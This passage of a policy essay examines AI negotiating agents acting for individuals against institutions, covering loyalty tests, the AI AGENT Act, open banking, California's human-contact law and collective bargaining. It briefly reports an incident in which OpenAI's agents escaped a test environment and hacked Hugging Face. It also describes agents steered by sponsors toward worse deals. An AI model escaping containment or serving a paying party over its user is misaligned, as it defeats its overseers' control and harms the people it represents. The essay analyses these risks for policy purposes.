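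### One provider on both sides

In Project Deal, Claude represented both the buyer and the seller in every trade, which a human lawyer could hardly do. The American Bar Association's rules don't let one lawyer represent several parties to a negotiation if their interests are fundamentally opposed, and they require informed consent for many lesser conflicts. They also generally treat all the lawyers in a firm as one lawyer, so a firm can't avoid the problem by assigning a different partner to each side.

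Two copies of a model are in some ways more separate than two partners, because they have no informal contact and neither has access to the other's instructions unless the provider connects them. A shared model also removes the gap in skill that cost Haiku's users money, so a customer who would otherwise have a weak agent might be better off sharing the company's model.

If a company pays a provider $5 million a year for customer service agents, and one of the company's customers pays the same provider $240 a year for a personal agent, the provider has an obvious reason to care more about satisfying the company. Even without ordering the customer's agent to lose, it might put less work into fixing a weakness in that agent that benefits the company.

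The company can also rent the model its customers use and rehearse each negotiation thousands of times to find the opening offer or wording that works best, an advantage no law firm could offer. In a mock shop built by Allouah and colleagues, sellers gained market share from a single rewrite of their product descriptions. A customer could rehearse against the company's model too, but would have much less reason to for one bill.

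Human agents who act for both sides generally have to tell both and get their consent. Providers could likewise disclose which model each side uses and what each side pays. This would at least let a customer choose a different provider for a large claim.

### Turning the duties into a standard

Legal scholars have proposed holding AI to the standards of human fiduciaries, whom the law requires to put someone else's interests first. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* adopts a "loyalty two-step", which combines a general duty with specific rules for each setting. The general duty covers unforeseen situations, while the specific rules, such as a spending limit, cover problems that are hard to solve by training a model. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports and researchers at Stanford have a similar aim in their Loyal Agents project, which works on technical standards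 and tests for agents that act for consumers.

One objection is that nobody can verify loyalty. Clients can sometimes catch a disloyal lawyer through a letter or a bank transfer, but a model's preference for one shop may come from its training, its instructions or the order of its search results. Stocker and Lehr warn that users may believe they have exclusive control of an agent when they don't. They add that the better an agent serves someone, the more that person trusts it, and the more harm it can do if it stops serving them well.

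Another objection is that loyal agents on both sides can leave everyone worse off. In the earlier example of the job candidate and the employer, both do well if their agents reveal that one cares most about salary and the other about office days. But an agent that knows the other side's priorities and hides its own might win both issues. If both agents hide their priorities because that seems best for their principals, they may end up with the deal that is worse for both sides.

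Loyal agents can avoid some of this, because an agent can usually reveal which issues matter most to its user without revealing how little the user would accept. But loyalty to one person gives an agent no reason to consider anyone outside the deal, such as the New York tenants whose rents rose after other tenants got lawyers. People could also spend more and more on agents just to keep up with one another, which Stocker and Lehr count among the possible drawbacks of a market where everyone bargains.

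### A loyalty test

The objection that loyalty is hard to verify is weaker for AI agents than for people, because a tester can give an agent the same task repeatedly. The tester can keep the user, the request and the available offers the same, change only who pays the provider, and compare the results.

*cost of disloyalty = user's average result when no seller pays − user's average result when a seller pays*

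A loyal agent should cost the person it represents about nothing. Its results should be judged on quality as well as price. For example, Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price, and counted the value as zero if the order missed any requirement.

For example, in the version of the sponsored-flight test that Maier and colleagues ran, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $700, a difference of $750 between the midpoints. If an agent recommended the expensive flight 46.9 percent of the time with sponsorship and never without it, a user who always followed its advice would lose about $352 per trip. With the comparison table, the loss would be $7.50.

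Companies' usual tests don't reveal whether an agent is loyal. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI travel agents that earn commissions, explains that companies normally measure whether a message leads to a booking. By that measure, a message that steers the traveller to a worse hotel with a higher commission can look as successful as one that finds them a better hotel.

An outside tester can insert a sponsor into a model's instructions, as Wu and colleagues did, but can't change a provider's real contracts. If the provider cooperates, testers could randomly vary which sellers pay it and make sure the agent's training and search tools reflect the change. Otherwise, they could send identical requests before and after a shop signs a deal with the provider, or compare plans with and without advertising. Those comparisons are weaker because the shop's prices or the model may have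 changed too.

The test needn't be expensive. By the rule of thumb used for the trial of internet bills, detecting an average loss of $5 would take 1,600 purchases in each group if results have a standard deviation of $50. Agents can make that many simulated purchases in a day. The provider shouldn't know which requests are tests, or it could behave well only on those.

An agent can pass a test of whether outside payments change its choices and still serve its user badly. It might always take the first offer, or always favour its maker's own shop. To catch both problems, the tester also has to compare each purchase with the best one available. Researchers can calculate the best purchase in a simulated market, but they would have to search for it in a real one.

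## Which rules and arrangements would help individuals most?

A loyal agent is of little use to someone whose bank won't let it log in, or to someone who has never heard of such agents. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed remedies for both problems. Some would help more people use agents or make those agents more skilful. Others would give people better alternatives if they can't reach a deal, or limit how institutions can respond. An alternative approach is to remove the need to negotiate.

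### A right to be represented

On 21 July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would stop the largest online companies from turning away a user's agent. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), covers services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, including shops and personal finance. Under the draft, users could appoint an agent to shop and manage their accounts on the same terms as themselves, provided the agent's maker had registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

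A company could still set security standards, but it would have to file them publicly and notify the FTC each time it refused an agent. The agent's maker would get time to fix the problem (the draft suggests 14 days) and could appeal. Any fees the company charged heavy users would have to be in proportion to the cost and risk of serving them, which would probably rule out fees meant to profit from agents.

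The right would mainly improve outside options. In the earlier pricing example, an agent that took over the trouble of switching saved the customer 12 without any extra skill. But the bill doesn't cover benefits offices, and most landlords and hospitals are far too small to fall under it.

Governments have forced companies to open up before. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, cites the 1968 Carterfone decision, which made American telephone monopolies let customers attach their own equipment, and the later right to keep a phone number when switching carriers. The European Union's Digital Markets Act has a similar aim for large platforms, though regulators have found it hard to enforce against Apple and Meta.

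The most serious objection is security, because opening an interface to outside agents gives attackers another way in. Warner himself cited an incident that month in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The reply is that agents already log in with borrowed passwords, and that a separate interface would let companies check an agent's identity and block it if it misbehaves.

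That reply doesn't cover honest mistakes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent's agreement binds its user, or who pays when an agent buys something its user never authorised. A right to use an agent is worth less to people who can't afford its errors. Congress could cap their losses, as it did at $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card.

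### Access to one's own data

An agent can't find its user the cheapest electricity tariff without knowing how much electricity they use. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), by Britain's competition authority, also warns that people who can't move their data or an agent's memory may get stuck with one provider. Data rights therefore help people switch agents as well as suppliers.

According to Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB's Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking*, a 2024 US rule would have made banks share customers' financial data, free of charge, with third parties the customers had authorised. Banks sued, and a court blocked the rule. The first compliance deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without banks having to comply, as Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) reports. By then, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had reopened several questions, including who may act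 as a consumer's "representative". The answer could decide whether an AI agent's maker qualifies as one.

In August 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent a new open banking proposal for White House review without publishing the text, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (2026) reports that the bureau was moving to let banks charge for data access. In Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026), experts said that either banks or financial technology companies would sue, depending on the fees.

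Banks pay to build and secure these connections, so some fee is reasonable, but a per-request fee can cancel the benefit for people with small balances. If a bank charges an agent 5 cents per request, checking a balance daily costs $18.25 a year. Moving $500 from an account paying 0.1 percent to one paying 3.5 percent earns only $17 more a year, which is less than the fee. Moving $10,000 earns $340 more, so the fee hardly matters. Checking monthly would cost 60 cents a year and solve most of the problem, but an agent that watches for sudden overdrafts has to check more often.

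Britain has gone further in law than in practice. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers set up "smart data" schemes, in which businesses share customers' data with authorised third parties, and the government wants more than 20 by 2035. CMS's *Smart Data 2035* lists ten initial sectors, including energy and telecoms. The government had promised to consult on banking in early 2026, but its later *Smart data multi sector call for evidence* still described that consultation as coming soon.

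### A person on the phone

A new California law addresses a different problem, chatbots that can't help customers and don't transfer them to a person. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), when a customer asks for a human, these businesses must make a good-faith effort to connect them to one within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. They also can't present a chatbot as a person.

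This limits an institution's ability to wear people down. It could also make agents more useful, because the language models in Liu's tests often failed to take a complaint further, and asking for a human is an easy step to build in. Employees can sometimes make exceptions that a chatbot can't.

However, the law exempts hospitals, even for billing, and only public prosecutors, not customers, can sue under it. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $5,000, which is 0.001 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered.

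Business groups argued that fixed time limits are too rigid. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) made this case against an earlier version of the bill, which allowed five minutes, and legislators then loosened the limit. Calls from AI agents are a newer difficulty. Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, expects agents to vastly increase demand on phone lines. If every agent asks for a human, people who call for themselves will wait longer. The law defines a customer as a natural person and doesn't mention requests by agents. A company could reasonably let an agent hold a place in the queue but expect its user to be available when someone answers.

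### Knowing which model is on the other side

People in Anthropic's office market didn't seem to notice when a weaker model cost them money, so it might help to tell people which model each side uses. Current rules require much less. California's law requires only that a chatbot not mislead people into thinking it is human, and British guidance is similar, according to SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law*.

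*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) proposes that agents carry credentials showing their underlying design, core capabilities and tools. A user could then tell an agent to deal only with others of the same capability level, which might slow an arms race for more capable agents. This could work between strangers trading a bicycle, but a tenant can't reject the landlord's agent for being too capable.

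Disclosure could even backfire by letting a company learn which model a customer uses and rehearse against it. A rule that required institutions to disclose their models, but personal agents to prove only that they had authority to act, would avoid this. A model's name would still be a poor guide to how a negotiation will go, since Liang and Xu found that capability barely predicted results between different companies' models. Customers would learn more from published figures on the average discount each kind of agent obtains.

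### Agents that no platform owns

Kapoor and colleagues are mainly concerned with who controls the agents. A platform agent belongs to a company that profits as an intermediary between users and sellers. An "agent advocate" represents only its user and ideally runs on the user's own device or a private cloud. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues predicted that platform agents would win by default because platforms already have the users, data and money. The rapid spread of Meta's Muse fits that prediction well.

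One proposal combines publicly funded models and computing power, open technical standards, and competition rules that stop platforms from blocking rivals' agents. Its supporters consider open models essential because a small company that builds on a closed model depends on the owner's goodwill. An owner that also runs a platform might forbid agents that draw revenue away from the platform.

A free public agent would do most for people who now get no help. Pew counted 2 million American debt suits for 2022. If 70 percent of them ended in default, 1.4 million people lost without answering. Assuming $5 of computing per person, an agent could draft all their answers for $7 million. Giving each person two hours of a lawyer's time at $150 an hour would cost $420 million. Finding these people and persuading them to answer would probably cost more than the computing.

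The objection to public agents is that the government is often the other party in a dispute. For example, an agent that helps people appeal refused benefits costs its own funder money. The worry is realistic, because Congress has barred federally funded legal aid offices from bringing class actions since 1996. An independent body with several years' guaranteed funding would be harder to pressure, and non-profit agents could handle disputes with public offices. Kapoor and colleagues concede that makers of agent advocates could also come to serve their own interests, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. They answer that an agent working across many sites frees its user from depending on any one of them, which earlier alternatives to the platforms couldn't do.

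Minimum standards could improve the agents people already have. Warner's draft would let the FTC recognise independent certifiers, as long as no single agent maker or platform supplies most of a certifier's income. Tests should focus on failures that a fixed standard can prevent, such as breaking a spending limit, missing a deadline or revealing the user's highest price, but no standard can guarantee the user a good deal. Certification might also drive out small providers of free agents, unless they can run a public set of tests themselves.

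### Bargaining together

Collective action by users often fails because organising it takes too much effort, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that agents could do some of that work. One agent bargaining for many people would have a repeat player's knowledge and could also threaten the institution with a larger loss than one person could.

Suppose a landlord charges $1,000 a month and can find five new tenants a month (the figures are invented). If one tenant leaves, the flat is empty for a month and the landlord loses $1,000. If 40 leave together, the last five flats stay empty for eight months, and the average flat is empty for 4.5 months, which loses the landlord $4,500. Bargaining together therefore worsens the landlord's outside option by $3,500 per tenant and increases the surplus by the same amount. With a bargaining share of 0.2, each tenant gains $700 without haggling any better.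 This works only if the tenants could leave, and they might struggle to find homes if all 40 households look at once.

Customers can instead improve their outside options by pooling their demand. In the earlier example, a customer whose agent handles all the switching pays 64 when a rival charges 70. If the rival offers 65 to win a large group, that customer's price falls to 60.

Claimants who pool their cases can also share risk. The injured driver with a 60 percent chance of $100,000 might accept $40,000 for fear of getting nothing. If 100 such claimants agreed to divide their winnings equally, each would still receive $60,000 on average, but the standard deviation of each payout would fall from about $49,000 to $4,900, provided the cases were independent. They would then have much less reason to accept that offer.

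Evidence from the energy market is encouraging. In 2018 Ofgem, the British regulator, ran a randomised trial with around 50,000 customers who had stayed on expensive default tariffs. A switching company negotiated one deal for the group. About 22 percent of customers offered help switched, saving roughly £300 a year each, compared with under 3 percent of those not offered it. The company already had their usage data, so the trial can't separate the effect of group negotiation from that of easier paperwork, but an AI agent could provide both.

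Competition law is the main obstacle to people bargaining together through a pooled agent. When independent sellers agree on a price, American courts normally treat them as a cartel, even if they are poorly paid. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until their fees rose. Employees who bargain through a union are exempt, but couriers and drivers whom companies class as contractors generally aren't. Groups of buyers get more lenient treatment, and European competition rules apply to businesses, not households. But the company running the pooled agent is a business, so its position is less clear.

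Legislators could exempt households and individual workers from antitrust law, but they would have to define the exemption carefully. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that landlords used its software to share private data and keep rents up. An exemption loose enough to cover RealPage's customers would do tenants more harm than good. The exemption should also forbid the pool's agent from working for the other side.

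### A mediator for the choice of agents

People can also end up worse off because each side picks the agent that suits it best. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose a mediator for this earlier stage, before any bargaining starts. In their example, two parties negotiate a contract. Each chooses a costly, capable model or a cheap one, and Player 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices. A party's payoff is

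*payoff = bargaining share × surplus − cost of its agent*

Better models increase the surplus but cost more. The tool increases the surplus too, and also shifts the shares toward Player 2.

| What the parties use | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Costly models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

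If left alone, the players end up in the first row, because Player 1 gains by choosing the cheap model whatever Player 2 does, and Player 2 always does best with the cheap model and the tool. But both would be better off in the second row. A mediator that bans the tool moves them to the third row, where the total is highest.

But the ban lowers Player 2's payoff by 0.05 and raises Player 1's by 0.72. If Player 2 is a tenant whose agent looks up local rents, a rule that maximises the total helps the landlord at the tenant's expense. Madmon and Tennenholtz recognise this problem and suggest a requirement that nobody lose. The second row meets that test, but each party would be tempted to leave it, because Player 1 could get 4.84 by switching to the cheap model and Player 2 could get 5.04 by switching and adding the tool. A penalty of 1 for doing so would remove both temptations, and neither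 party would ever incur it. The mediator would need to know which agents the parties were really using, so this remedy depends on some form of disclosure.

The researchers also simulated many markets using existing bargaining results for 13 language models. Limiting both sides to one company's models, with one outdated model excluded, raised their combined payoff by about 11 percent. Recommending particular pairs of models and offering vouchers for following the advice raised it by about 30 percent. These payoffs are averages across the simulated markets, so they don't show what would happen between a customer and an insurer.

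Madmon and Tennenholtz expect that the mediator would often be the platform, which can already restrict the models on offer. That is close to the control Kapoor and colleagues want to prevent. An ombudsman or a court would be a safer mediator for disputes between individuals and institutions.

### Making negotiation unnecessary

Apart from California's right to reach a human, these remedies mostly rely on people having an agent, which some never will. Since 2019, most large British broadband and landline companies have automatically compensated customers for slow repairs and missed appointments, under a scheme set up with the regulator, Ofcom. Before that, by Ofcom's estimate, only about one in seven affected customers got any compensation.

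Suppose a company owes 1,000 customers $50 each, and 15 percent claim it without help. If 40 percent get an agent that succeeds nine times in ten, and the rest behave as before, 450 people get their money: 360 with an agent and 90 without. Automatic payment reaches nearly all 1,000, including those who have no phone, speak no English or don't know the company owes them anything. It requires no skill with AI agents, and it saves the company from reading claims.

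Before entering a default judgment, a debt court could similarly use software to check that the debt is recent enough to sue over and that the documents name the right person. This would protect people who never respond to the lawsuit, whom even a free personal agent might miss. But software can't determine whether someone has already paid, so defendants would still need help with disputed facts.

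Fixed prices help individuals less than they seem to. Since 2022, British insurers have had to offer renewing home and motor customers a price no higher than a new customer would pay. This rule protects people who don't haggle, but an insurer can comply without lowering its average price, like the firm in the earlier example that charged everyone 83.20.

Automatic rules are therefore the better remedy when an institution already has the facts and the amount is clear. They reach the people who are worst at claiming, and nobody gains by buying a better agent. They work badly when a decision depends on a person's circumstances, such as whether a patient needs a scan, and institutions can lobby to keep the fixed amounts low. In competitive markets, giving agents access and letting people move their data should help more, because both make it easier to switch to a competitor. Tenants and others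 with few alternatives would probably gain more from bargaining together than from having better agents of their own.

Giving individuals AI negotiators may also make simpler rules easier to pass, such as one requiring insurers to pay clear claims automatically. An insurer that expects 50 appeals has a strong reason to oppose such a rule. If agents file 600, paying clear claims automatically could be cheaper than handling the appeals.
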